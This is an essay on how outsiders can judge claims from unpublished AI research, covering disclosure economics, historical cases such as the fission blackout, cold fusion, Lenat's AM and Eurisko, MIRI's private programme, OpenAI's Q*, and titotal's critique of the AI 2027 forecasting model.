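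An embargo makes public research a less reliable guide to current work. An embargoed paper that appears in October describes work that was ready by April at the latest. Readers also can't assume that the missing papers contain breakthroughs. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind held back work showing Google's models performing worse and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's.

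Companies also face pressures to disclose. In the interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear answer about what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep the models internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. But participants also mentioned the need to earn money from new capabilities, leaks by staff, and a culture of boasting. These pressures would probably make it hard for a company to hide a major advance completely, though it could easily hide how the advance worked.

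### When silence means bad news

Economists have studied silence in a simpler setting, where a seller knows how good a product is and a buyer doesn't. The basic argument is that if the seller can prove the product's quality at no cost, and the buyer knows this, the buyer should assume that anything the seller withholds is unfavourable (Grossman 1981, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*; Milgrom 1981, *Good News and Bad News*).

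The same reasoning can apply to research groups that want to impress investors. Suppose each group has a result worth somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. A group can reveal the true value or stay silent, but it can't lie. If every group stayed silent, investors would value each result at the average, 50. Groups with results above 50 would therefore do better by revealing them. Investors would realise that the silent groups were all below 50, and would value their results at 25. Groups between 25 and 50 would then reveal theirs too, which would bring the estimate down to 12.5. This would continue until only a group with a worthless result had no reason to reveal it.

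The conclusion changes if revealing a result costs the group something, say 10 for the staff time spent preparing the evidence. Let *t* be the value of a result that a group would be equally willing to reveal or withhold. Revealing it leaves the group with *t* − 10. Withheld results lie between 0 and *t*, so investors value them at *t* ÷ 2. Setting these equal gives *t* = 20. Groups with results below 20 stay silent, and investors value those results at 10. Silence still lowers investors' estimate of a result, but they no longer conclude that it is worthless.

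A fixed cost may be a poor description of AI research, because rivals gain more from copying a better method. Suppose disclosure gives them 60% of the result's value. If every group stays silent, investors will value each result at 50, while even a group with a result worth 100 would keep only 40 by revealing it. No group has a reason to speak, and investors learn nothing from silence. If rivals gained only 40%, the best group would keep 60, so it would speak, and the other groups would follow as before. Every group can therefore stay silent when rivals gain more than half the value, but this depends on what investors believe. If they assumed that any silent group had a worthless result, every group with something to show would still do better by speaking.

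Outsiders may also not know whether a group has any evidence to disclose. The accounting researcher Ronald Dye analysed this problem in a 1985 paper, *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. Suppose again that disclosure is free, but only half of the groups have tested their ideas. The untested ideas are worth 50 on average. A group can't prove that it hasn't run a test, so investors can't tell whether a silent group has a poor result or none. Tested groups then stay silent if their result is below about 41, and investors value every silent group's idea at about 41. Roughly 29% of the silent groups are hiding a result, and the rest have none. Even if nine groups in ten have run the test, those with results below about 24 can still hide them. A later economics paper, *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, reaches a similar result for a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive.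 The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, and buyers can't treat the silence as proof of poor quality.

How much outsiders can infer from an AI company's silence depends on what it is withholding. A company has good reason to keep even an excellent training method from rivals, but much less reason to withhold a probability or date for AGI. If it makes confident general statements about AGI but won't give a number, outsiders have somewhat better grounds for suspecting that the number would be unimpressive, although nobody at the company may have worked one out.

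These models assume that the silent group wants outsiders to think highly of its work. A group afraid of starting a race may prefer outsiders to underestimate it and, if so, will be most careful to hide its strongest results. An outsider who doesn't know the group's motive can't be sure whether silence is evidence for or against a breakthrough.

### The missing fission papers and the Soviet shuttle

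Some outsiders have drawn large conclusions from secrecy. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without an outside trigger, and they reported it in an American journal. Early in 1942 Flyorov went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. The historian David Holloway recounts in *Stalin and the Bomb* that Flyorov found no response and noticed that the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet project.

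Flyorov was right. American physicists had begun holding back fission papers in 1940 under a voluntary arrangement with the journals, and their government was now pursuing a bomb. (Soviet spies in Britain had already sent Moscow reports about the British bomb project, so it's unclear how much difference his letter made.)

Physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in the year after its discovery, so the sudden stop needed an explanation. They were unlikely to have lost interest, but many had moved to other military work such as radar, which could explain the silence without a bomb project. Suppose the silence was 90% likely if the Americans were working on a bomb, and 30% likely if their physicists were simply busy elsewhere. The likelihood ratio would be 3, enough to raise the probability of a bomb project from 50% to 75%.

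The Space Shuttle story told by one of Taylor's commenters is broadly accurate too. In the 1970s NASA promoted the Shuttle as a cheap way to reach orbit and talked of as many as 60 flights a year. According to Bart Hendrickx and Bert Vis's history *Energiya-Buran*, Soviet analysts couldn't see what would justify so many flights and suspected a military purpose. One fear was that the Shuttle could dive from orbit to attack Moscow. The Soviet government approved its own version, Buran, in 1976. It flew once, without a crew, in 1988.

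The US Air Force influenced the Shuttle's size and shape, and the Shuttle later carried secret military satellites. But the Air Force's involvement was public, and no plan for an attack from orbit has come to light. The flight estimates were just far too optimistic, and the Shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year.

The Soviet analysts were right that the official case was weak, but they gave too little weight to the possibility that NASA believed it. Suppose a weak official case is 90% likely if a project has a hidden purpose. It might still be 60% likely without one, because people who promote large public projects often exaggerate the benefits. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, so the evidence for the feared weapon was weak. Building a copy might still have been a reasonable precaution if the weapon was terrible enough.

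A group can make Flyorov's kind of inference harder by withholding nearly everything. The missing subject stood out because American journals continued to publish other physics. If MIRI had held back only its dangerous results, outsiders might have inferred from the gaps roughly where the danger lay, but a general policy of non-disclosure gives much less away. DeepMind's reported embargo covers only certain papers, so a close observer might still notice that a productive team had stopped publishing on one topic while its members remained at the company. The team might have made a breakthrough or might be stuck, but an observer could learn more from its silence than from a general fall in the number of papers.

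## What is gained and lost by waiting for publication?

An outsider who doesn't want to guess what a missing paper means can wait for it to appear. Many scientists would say this is the right approach, because they think a result counts as evidence for other people once those people can examine it. Before that, outsiders have only the researchers' word for it.

In a 1942 essay on the norms of science, the sociologist Robert Merton described "organised scepticism": scientists are supposed to withhold judgement until they have compared a claim with the evidence, however eminent the person making it. They can't do this for work they can't see, so organised scepticism depends on another of Merton's norms, that discoveries belong to the whole community, and he called secrecy "the antithesis of this norm".

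Merton was describing an ideal. In the 1970s Ian Mitroff interviewed 42 scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks and found that they often guarded their work and clung to their theories. Some argued that this stubbornness was useful, because someone has to keep defending a new idea until it can be tested.

In 1969 Franz Ingelfinger, the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that it would not publish findings that had already appeared elsewhere, including in the news. He mainly wanted to keep the journal's contents new. His successor, Arnold Relman, defended the Ingelfinger rule by arguing that patients shouldn't hear about a treatment before reviewers had checked the evidence and doctors could read it.

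Physicists were more relaxed about sharing work before publication. They had long mailed drafts to one another, and since 1991 they have put them on arXiv, a free online server for preprints. AI researchers also use arXiv, so in their field "waiting for publication" often means waiting only for a preprint.

### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, at room temperature. They had passed a current through a palladium electrode in a jar of heavy water and measured more heat than they thought chemistry could explain. They were hurrying partly because a physicist at a nearby university was about to report related work. Their paper, published in April, left out some details that other laboratories needed to repeat the experiment. It also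 gave no results from running it with ordinary water, an obvious check on whether the heat came from fusion.

Laboratories around the world tried to copy the experiment from news reports and faxed drafts. A team at Georgia Tech announced that it had detected neutrons, a sign of fusion, but withdrew the claim within days because its detector was reacting to heat. In early May, Caltech researchers reported at a physics meeting in Baltimore that they had found nothing. In November a US government panel concluded that the evidence for a new nuclear process was not persuasive. By then Utah had set aside $5 million of public money for cold fusion research.

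The missing details made the failures less informative. Suppose a competent laboratory with full instructions had a 90% chance of seeing the extra heat if the effect was real, and no chance if it wasn't. A failure would then be ten times as likely if the effect was not real as if it was (100% versus 10%). If the laboratory had to guess at the instructions, and its chance of seeing a real effect fell to 30%, a failure would be only about 1.4 times as likely (100% versus 70%). Many supporters replied that the sceptics had used the wrong palladium or stopped too soon.

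The early announcement had one advantage. It led so many people to test the claim that most physicists had given up on it within about six weeks, which is faster than many journals review a paper. But they could do this only because the apparatus was fairly cheap and simple. Outsiders can't run their own tests on an unreleased AI model.

### How titotal tested the AI 2027 model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes people in 2027. The group also published the model behind its dates, including the code. In June a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model.

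The model estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions starts from METR's measurements of time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a person. At an 80% success rate, the best AI in early 2025 had a time horizon of about 15 minutes. The model keeps doubling that time horizon until it reaches the length the forecaster thinks a superhuman coder would need. It runs many times with slightly different inputs, and its median is the date by which half the runs have reached that length.

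titotal's main objection was to the shape of the curve. The authors gave 45% of the weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. However many doublings there are, these times never add up to more than 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so by about the start of 2029 the AI can handle tasks of any length at all. The starting point makes no difference. An AI that could manage only tasks lasting a few billionths of a second would get there on the same day. But the 10% matters enormously. At 5% the limit is 90 months, and at 15% it is 30. The authors had chosen 10% by judgement, and the model made no allowance for being wrong about it.

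AI Futures Project defended the curve in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It argued that an AI able to do everything skilled people can do would have no upper limit on its time horizon, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point. The group also thought that an AI with a much shorter time horizon would be doubling it more slowly, so anyone who changes the starting point should change the first doubling time too. This answers the objection about billionths of a second, but it isn't evidence for the 10% figure. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, later tried to estimate that figure from his own experience of coding projects. He got about 7% when he compared tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks, and 30% when he compared weeks with years, but he didn't consider this strong evidence.

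The clearest mistake was in how the model treated AI's help with research. The forecasters thought AI was making research 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast once there was a superhuman coder. For the halfway point, the code took the square root of 1.1 × 8.5, which is about 3.1. titotal applied the same formula to earlier years and found that the figure dropped below 1, which would mean AI had slowed research down. Lifland had meant to apply the formula only to the *extra* speed, which was 0.1 at the start and 7.5 at the end. That gives about 0.9 at the halfway point, so research would be only 1.9 times as fast. Correcting the bug pushed the median date back by nine months. The write-up contained almost no equations, so critics would probably have missed the bug without the code.

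titotal found problems with the presentation too. In the more elaborate version of the model, which the authors preferred, they had fitted a curve to AI scores on a set of research tasks, but the simulations used the forecasters' own estimates instead. The authors agreed that they hadn't made this fully clear. A graph they had promoted was a simplified sketch that hadn't come from the model, and when they went back to it they found that it had a bug of its own. titotal made a mistake as well, by saying that the write-up left out one of the estimates, and withdrew this once the authors pointed it out.

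Some of the criticism applied to any model of this kind. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted them, including one in which a superhuman coder arrives in less than a year and one in which it never arrives. The authors said that section of the criticism would have suited their own blog.

They paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Fixing everything the two had raised, and a few small problems the authors had found themselves, moved Lifland's median for the simpler version from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The lower figure supports the authors' continued view that 2027 was plausible, but the published model had made it look more likely than not.

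At the end of 2025 the group replaced the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the arrival of the superhuman coder in December 2031 if every input is set to Lifland's median, compared with January 2027 on the faster curve in the old model. About two of the five extra years come from expecting less help from AI before then. The group had assumed, without noticing, that research doesn't get harder as the easy discoveries run out. Slower growth in computing power and staff adds about a year, the computing power needed for experiments adds another, and revised inputs account for the rest. The group wrote that these improvements had changed their views more than the new data had.

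Outsiders could also test the new model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) replaced the new model's 33 adjustable inputs with 8. One of the 33 had taken the place of titotal's 10%, and changing it could move the date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The group had corrected the bug, but its forecast still depended heavily on a guess about that input.

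Forecasters who publish a model can still use secret evidence as well. Kokotajlo wrote in December that he had "some private info" pointing towards somewhat earlier dates. Readers couldn't assess this information, but they could see the model's result and his other reasons, and that he had left his median at the model's result.

Readers could also compare the scenario with events as they happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project's estimate was 70% to 90%.

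*AI 2027* did not rest on a hidden breakthrough, so the episode doesn't show how well critics would assess a forecast based on a laboratory's secret experiment. The critics tested the reasoning that led from the evidence to a date. Forecasters with secret evidence need that kind of reasoning too, and they could often publish it without revealing the evidence.

### What publication doesn't guarantee

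The authors said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text of *AI 2027* before it came out, but the bug was still in the code on the day of release. Formal peer review has similar gaps. Sara Schroter and colleagues tested this in a 2008 study by sending reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* papers that contained nine deliberate major errors. On average the reviewers found about three. (Mathematics is partly an exception, because a computer can check some proofs line by line.)

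A published paper may also leave out what readers would need to repeat the work. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave many test scores but, citing competition and safety, left out the model's size, training data and training method. In May 2024 *Nature* published Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3 without the code for the system, which predicts the shapes of biological molecules. The paper had passed peer review, but other researchers couldn't run the full system themselves. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of complaint, and the company released the code for academic use six months after publication.

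Scientists are also struggling to keep up with the number of papers. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reported that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. AI tools contributed to the increase, and the submissions generated almost 9,000 support requests. On 1 October, arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions a month while it improves its moderation.

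arXiv received about 42,000 new papers in October despite its cap on submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns. It will hardly affect a company with hundreds of researchers, but it might restrict a critic working alone. Rejected papers also count towards the cap, and the biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that the time of volunteer moderators now determines how much science enters the record.

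arXiv's moderators don't check whether results are correct, so that is left to readers, and a reader with twice as many papers to choose from will presumably give each less attention. Publication is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that anyone independent has looked closely at the work.

Finally, a corrected forecast can still be wrong. The biggest change in the December model was a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, using METR's assessment of Anthropic, that AI was already speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this below 4%. They now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. METR's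 estimate is very uncertain, but if it is roughly right, the faulty April 2025 model may prove more accurate on dates than the improved one. People who moved their forecasts later because of titotal's critique still reasoned well, since a bug in a model is no reason to expect AI progress sooner.

### When publication comes too late

In *AI 2027*, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after the story was released. Critics published their main objections within two months of the release, and the authors published a new model within nine. That is quick by academic standards, but it took more than a third of the 23 months, even though the original model was public from the first day. If the authors had kept that model secret for a year, a reader who waited for the corrected version would have had about two months left before the predicted arrival.

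A strict rule of waiting for publication works worst for forecasts about the near future, where delay matters most. Medical editors recognised this problem and came to allow exceptions to the Ingelfinger rule for findings that affected public health, so that doctors could hear about a dangerous drug before the paper appeared.

If a group withholds a result as an information hazard, outsiders who wait for publication may never take it into account. Waiting also gives a careless group that publishes everything more influence over public forecasts than a careful group that doesn't.

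Waiting for publication before changing an estimate at all is hard to justify. Unpublished testimony is usually weak evidence, but weak evidence should still move an estimate slightly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a small amount of weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying, in public and in private, that automated research was coming soon. The reasoning was that if nobody at the companies had expected automated coding by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt that it would arrive by then, so the expectations of those who did had to count slightly in its favour.

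### Believing a claim and preparing for it

People often treat "I'm not convinced" as a reason to do nothing. Whether it is one depends on what doing nothing would cost.

Suppose a company says it has an unpublished result showing that a harmful event is coming. Preparing for the event costs 1, and being caught unprepared costs 20. If the claim is true, the event has a 30% chance of happening before publication. Publication will show for certain whether the claim is true, and there will then be time to prepare at the same price.

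Anyone who prepares now loses 1 whether or not the claim is true, while anyone who waits loses nothing if it is false. If the claim is true, the person who waits has a 30% chance of losing 20 and a 70% chance of losing 1, an average loss of 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 1 = 6.7. If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, the average loss from waiting is 6.7 × *p*, which is less than 1 only when *p* is below 1 ÷ 6.7, or about 15%.

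Someone who thinks the claim is 20% likely should therefore say that it is probably false, but still buy the protection without waiting for a journal to approve the evidence.

The threshold depends heavily on how likely the event is to come first:

| Chance that the event comes before publication, if the claim is true | Waiting is cheaper if the claim's probability is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 34% |
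| 30% | 15% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 5% |

The last row covers evidence the company will never publish. Waiting then brings no information, so the threshold is the cost divided by the loss, 1 ÷ 20. If publication were certain to come first, waiting would never cost more.

The example favors waiting because it assumes that publication reveals whether a claim is true. If reviewers and readers instead catch only half of the false claims, people who waited will prepare needlessly for the other half. The average loss from waiting when a claim is false is then 0.5, and the threshold drops from 15% to about 8%. Weaker review therefore makes published claims less credible and also weakens the case for waiting for them.

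Partial preparation is usually possible. For example, a government might write an emergency plan without yet paying to carry it out, or a student might choose a degree that is easy to leave after a year. Suppose such a measure means a loss of 0.2 but halves the loss from being caught unprepared, and full preparation is still possible after publication. On the original figures, the partial measure has the lowest expected loss when the claim's probability is between about 7% and 22%.

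### How long different people would wait

The strictest position is that nobody should rely on a forecast until specialists have reviewed the evidence for it. The scientists who asked Ursula von der Leyen to withdraw her remark about human-level AI in 2026 were close to this view, at least for official statements. Following this rule would have saved Utah money on cold fusion in 1989, but it would also rule out nearly everything people use to forecast AI. For example, titotal used data from METR's time-horizon study as the main comparison, while warning readers that the study had not yet been peer reviewed and that nobody had repeated it.

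titotal's own standard was that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model unless it has a strong theoretical justification or has done well against real data. By that standard the *AI 2027* model failed on both counts, and publishing it didn't change that. titotal offered no replacement, and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI and avoid anything that could "blow up in your face" if the forecast was wrong.

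The AI Futures Project agreed about robust plans but said such plans must also work if AGI comes soon. Lifland's example was the decision to go to law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over decades. A student who ignores AGI as too speculative is in effect assuming that it is far away, while one who avoids all expensive commitments because the future is uncertain is assuming that it may be near. Since both are already making assumptions about timing, Lifland would rather they wrote down a probability, such as a 10% chance of AGI before graduation, and checked whether it changed the decision. At 10%, he thought the student should probably still go.

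This is a good argument against refusing to estimate, but it doesn't show that a complicated model gives a better estimate than an educated guess. The project's answer was that intuition plus a model is better than intuition alone. The record so far is mixed. In April 2025, Lifland's instinct was that the model's dates were too early, and he was glad he had assumed so when the model turned out to have errors. Less than a year after he wrote that, he had moved most of the way back.

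Some people now think there is no time for a long review. Lifland and colleagues published their November forecast quickly, warned that it might contain errors, and called for an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowdown in developing the most advanced AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano has also called for a pause and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. As in the worked example, an event expected within a year is likely to come before any thorough review of the evidence.

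But a pause would cause a much larger loss than the precaution in that example. Suppose the pause meant a loss of 5 instead of 1, the event would still cause a loss of 20, and there was a 90% chance of the event coming before publication. Waiting would then have the lower expected loss as long as the claim's probability was below about 27%. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI automating its own research in 2027 well above that. A sceptic could accept this calculation and still oppose a pause, either because they thought the claim was only 10% likely or because they expected a pause to do harm of its own, such as handing the lead to a less careful developer.

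## How did earlier claims from unpublished work turn out?

Anyone deciding whether to prepare for a claimed breakthrough needs a rough probability that the claim is true. The natural way to estimate it is to check how often people with hidden evidence have been right. In a few cases, enough documents exist to compare what people claimed, what outsiders could see at the time, and what came out later. A reader can then work out what a careful outsider should have believed, which isn't always what turned out to be true.

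### AM's discoveries

In 1976 Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, completed AM, a program that explored mathematics on its own. It started with simple ideas about sets and lists, plus 243 rules of thumb, called heuristics, for making new concepts from old ones and choosing which to pursue. Lenat reported that AM discovered numbers, multiplication and primes. It also proposed Goldbach's conjecture, an 18th-century claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, after adding only primes and finding that the results were the even numbers.

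Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that Lenat's program AM seemed to "bring the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep". Lenat hadn't given a date for such machines. Readers inferred that they were near from AM, which most of them had never run.

Lenat's thesis gave readers a lot of detail about his program AM. It showed AM at work, listed the heuristics in English and named the files to load on a Stanford computer. But few people elsewhere could load those files, so most had to judge the program by its description.

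Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM: a case study in AI methodology*, complained that Lenat's techniques were "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". They couldn't tell from Lenat's thesis where AM stored some of its rules or when it ran them. Some printed rules began with a condition like "after trying to", but the thesis didn't explain how the program kept track of what it had tried. They saw this as part of a wider habit in AI. A researcher would build an impressive program and write a tidy theory of how it worked, and people would believe the theory because the program existed, even if the program worked some other way.

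Lenat agreed with much of this. While drafting a reply, he admitted to some sloppiness but said his critics had correctly guessed the missing details, such as that AM kept a record of what it had tried. He took this as a sign that the thesis wasn't *too* sloppy. The 243 heuristics appeared in the code as about 150, some of them very large, because he had written rules that worked together as single blocks. He insisted that he had described the program's overall control structure accurately.

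Haase, who rebuilt part of AM at MIT, found a more interesting gap in the discovery of numbers. AM loosened its test for whether two lists were equal into a test for whether they were the same length. One of its rules then looked for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same length equal, and found one by replacing every item with the symbol T, so that a list of three items became T T T. AM took this step itself, but Lenat supplied part of its meaning by naming these rows of Ts "Numbers". The rule never produced anything else, because it could recognise only a few simple changes to lists and could do nothing further with a row of Ts.

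In his 1983 paper *EURISKO*, Lenat himself explained why AM had succeeded at all. AM made new concepts by altering short pieces of code in Lisp, a programming language with deep ties to mathematics, so a small change to the code for one useful mathematical idea often produced another. When he tried the same method on the heuristics, the new rules were almost always useless or worse. AM had stalled because it couldn't invent heuristics for the fields it was opening up. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown's published reply to Ritchie and Hanna, says that adding this ability proved "much more difficult than was realized initially".

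A careful reader in 1976 should therefore have accepted that AM produced the concepts, but the result was weak support for predictions about future progress. Nobody yet knew why the method worked or, therefore, whether it would work elsewhere, and even a perfect description of the code might not have settled that.

AM at least existed and ran. McDermott mocked a worse practice in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), published the year Lenat finished AM, under the heading "Only a Preliminary Version of the Program was Actually Implemented". A researcher builds version I of a program, finds its faults, and then writes as if listing them amounted to building version II. Other people leave the problem alone because it looks solved. McDermott admitted doing this himself, and Ireson-Paine, who summarised the paper 33 years later, thought it was still common.

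### Eurisko and its missing code

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could invent new heuristics as well as new concepts. Its most famous result came in a war game with more than a hundred pages of rules, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Eurisko's fleet won the American national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played. Most opponents had about 20 large ships with huge guns, while Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and full of small missiles. After the first exchange of fire in a typical battle, Eurisko had 81 ships left and its opponent had 15. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with a different fleet.

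Outsiders had no reason to doubt the wins, which took place in front of rival players, but they couldn't see how much of the work the program had done. Lenat explained in his 1983 paper that he had let Eurisko run overnight and gone through its heuristics each morning, removing bad ones and rewarding those he liked. If he did this once for every 12 hours or so of machine time, he would have reviewed the heuristics about a hundred times over the program's 1,300 hours of computing. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. He also described many of its best ideas as loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101.

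But the same paper reported that Eurisko found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. The program could alter the code that controlled its own operation, but Lenat wrote that this had "always resulted in bugs".

Readers remembered Eurisko's victories. In late 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *EURISKO article obtained*, called the program the "record holder in seed AI", meaning AI that can improve itself. He had just obtained one of Lenat's articles after years of searching and still hadn't seen the source code. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes Eurisko as one of the first recursively self-improving systems. That description has some basis, since Eurisko rewrote its heuristics and some of the new ones helped. But it was already fairly clear in 1983 that Eurisko couldn't keep improving itself without a person tidying up each morning.

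Outsiders could not see the source code of Doug Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko for four decades. White_Flame writes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the programs had intrigued people for over 40 years "with their grand claims but few eyewitnesses", and that Lenat said he had kept no copies. Lenat died in August 2023. That November, White_Flame searched for file names printed in the AM thesis and found both programs in an archive of old Stanford files, where a password had protected them during Lenat's lifetime. Another enthusiast later got Eurisko running with almost no changes.

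The discovery shows that Eurisko existed, but it doesn't settle the 60/40 split. Lenat later worked on a machine at Xerox, where the program and its changes were stored in a single memory file, and a former colleague is certain that this file is long gone. To repeat the 1981 result, someone would also need the edits Lenat made over a hundred or so mornings. Evidence that stays unpublished can be lost in the meantime, and then even an owner who is willing to share it can't.

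### MIRI's forecast and MIRI's research

MIRI made a forecast and started a secret research programme at about the same time, and the two are easy to confuse. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017), MIRI's staff said they now thought AGI was likely to arrive sooner than they had previously believed. Most of the reasons they gave were public. AI was attracting more money and talent, DeepMind, OpenAI and other leading groups had made AGI their stated goal, and AlphaGo had gone from losing to professional Go players to beating the best of them within months, without any major new idea. MIRI added that its list was far from complete, so some of the staff may have had private reasons too.

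The staff still saw a "medium-to-high probability" of no AGI by 2035, but they considered an earlier date moderately more likely than they had a year or two before. As of 2026, that change looks like it was in the right direction. But nobody will be able to score the forecast properly, because "medium-to-high" could mean 55% or 85%.

MIRI also announced that it would explore some "very preliminary" research directions and keep that work private at least until late 2017. The staff had already changed their view of how soon AGI might come, which was part of why they changed their research, so the forecast didn't come from this private work.

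The research went badly. In an appeal that December, MIRI (2017) reminded donors that "experiment" means most things don't work. Two years later it reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. The work was also going too slowly given how soon he thought AGI might come. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved on to new experiments. By 2024 MIRI expected to put policy and communications ahead of research.

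MIRI's record on its public research gave outsiders no sign of habitual optimism. For 2015 and 2016, it had made predictions like its later ones for 2018, on a scale from 1 to 5. Five of the ten were exactly right, three were too high and two were too low. The predicted and actual scores both total 28, though MIRI scored its own work and warned that the scores can't really be added together, since three small results aren't worth one large one. This record gave outsiders a reasonable basis for trusting MIRI, but little information about how a much more ambitious project would go.

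In 2018, a careful outsider who believed everything MIRI said about its secret programme should have given it only a small chance of success. MIRI hoped to find an entirely new foundation for AI, which few groups of any size have done, and it said that most attempts fail. Donors could still have been right to fund the programme, because a small chance of making AI safe might be worth a lot more than MIRI spent. Its total spending, including other research, rose from about $1.9 million in 2017 to a little over $7.4 million in 2020.

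Outsiders also have to take the group's word that the project failed, since most of the work remains unpublished. But an admission of failure is more believable than a claim of success would have been, because a research charity has little to gain by telling its donors that its main project has failed.

### Q\* and o1

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. On 22 November Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. Some people at OpenAI thought a project called Q\* might be a breakthrough on the way to AGI. With enough computing power, it could reportedly solve certain mathematical problems, though only at the level of schoolchildren. The Information published a similar account the same day. Reuters hadn't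 seen the letter and couldn't verify what Q\* could do.

Outsiders had a name, a vague description and little other evidence. The day before his dismissal, Altman had told a conference that he had recently been in the room for one of the four big advances in OpenAI's history. In May 2023 OpenAI had published research on training a model to check each step of a mathematical solution. But GPT-4 had already scored 92% on a standard set of school maths problems that March, so solving such problems was not new. Any breakthrough had to be in *how* Q\* solved them, which the reports barely covered.

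Experts interpreted these details very differently, and none of them could test their guesses. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told people to ignore the "complete nonsense" about Q\*. He thought it was probably OpenAI's attempt to get models to plan, which every leading laboratory was working on. Gary Marcus pointed out that OpenAI had delivered less than it promised in earlier announcements. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about language models, guessed that Q\* searched through many possible lines of reasoning and used a second model to score the steps. Others took the name as a clue, since Q-learning and A\* are well-known algorithms.

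In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry, formerly known as Q\*. Two people said they had seen demonstrations in which Q\* answered science and maths questions too hard for the models then on sale. On 12 September OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI reported that the full version of o1 solved 74% of the problems in a difficult American school competition, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o.

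The link between Q\* and o1 is likely but not proven. The press widely identified o1 as Strawberry, and OpenAI hinted at this by including a coded message in its launch post that reads "There are three R's in strawberry". The connection between Strawberry and Q\* rests mainly on Reuters' reporting. OpenAI has never published a description of Q\*, and Altman told an interviewer who asked about it in March 2024 that the company wasn't ready to talk about it. Even if all three names refer to one project, OpenAI worked on it for almost ten more months between the leak and the release, and outsiders don't know how much of o1 depended on the result that excited people in 2023.

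The November reports had bundled together several claims, and these did not do equally well:

| Reported in November 2023 | What came out later |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had a project called Q\* | True. OpenAI acknowledged it in a message to staff, and Altman later called the story an "unfortunate leak" |
| It was good at maths | Probably true, if Q\* led to o1 |
| Some staff saw it as a breakthrough | Probably true, and reasonable of them if it led to o1 |
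| A letter about it came before Altman's dismissal | Disputed. A source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter |
| The discovery could threaten humanity | No public evidence about Q\* itself |

Many readers had also assumed that the discovery led to the dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's review, which found that the board had not acted out of concern about safety or the pace of development.

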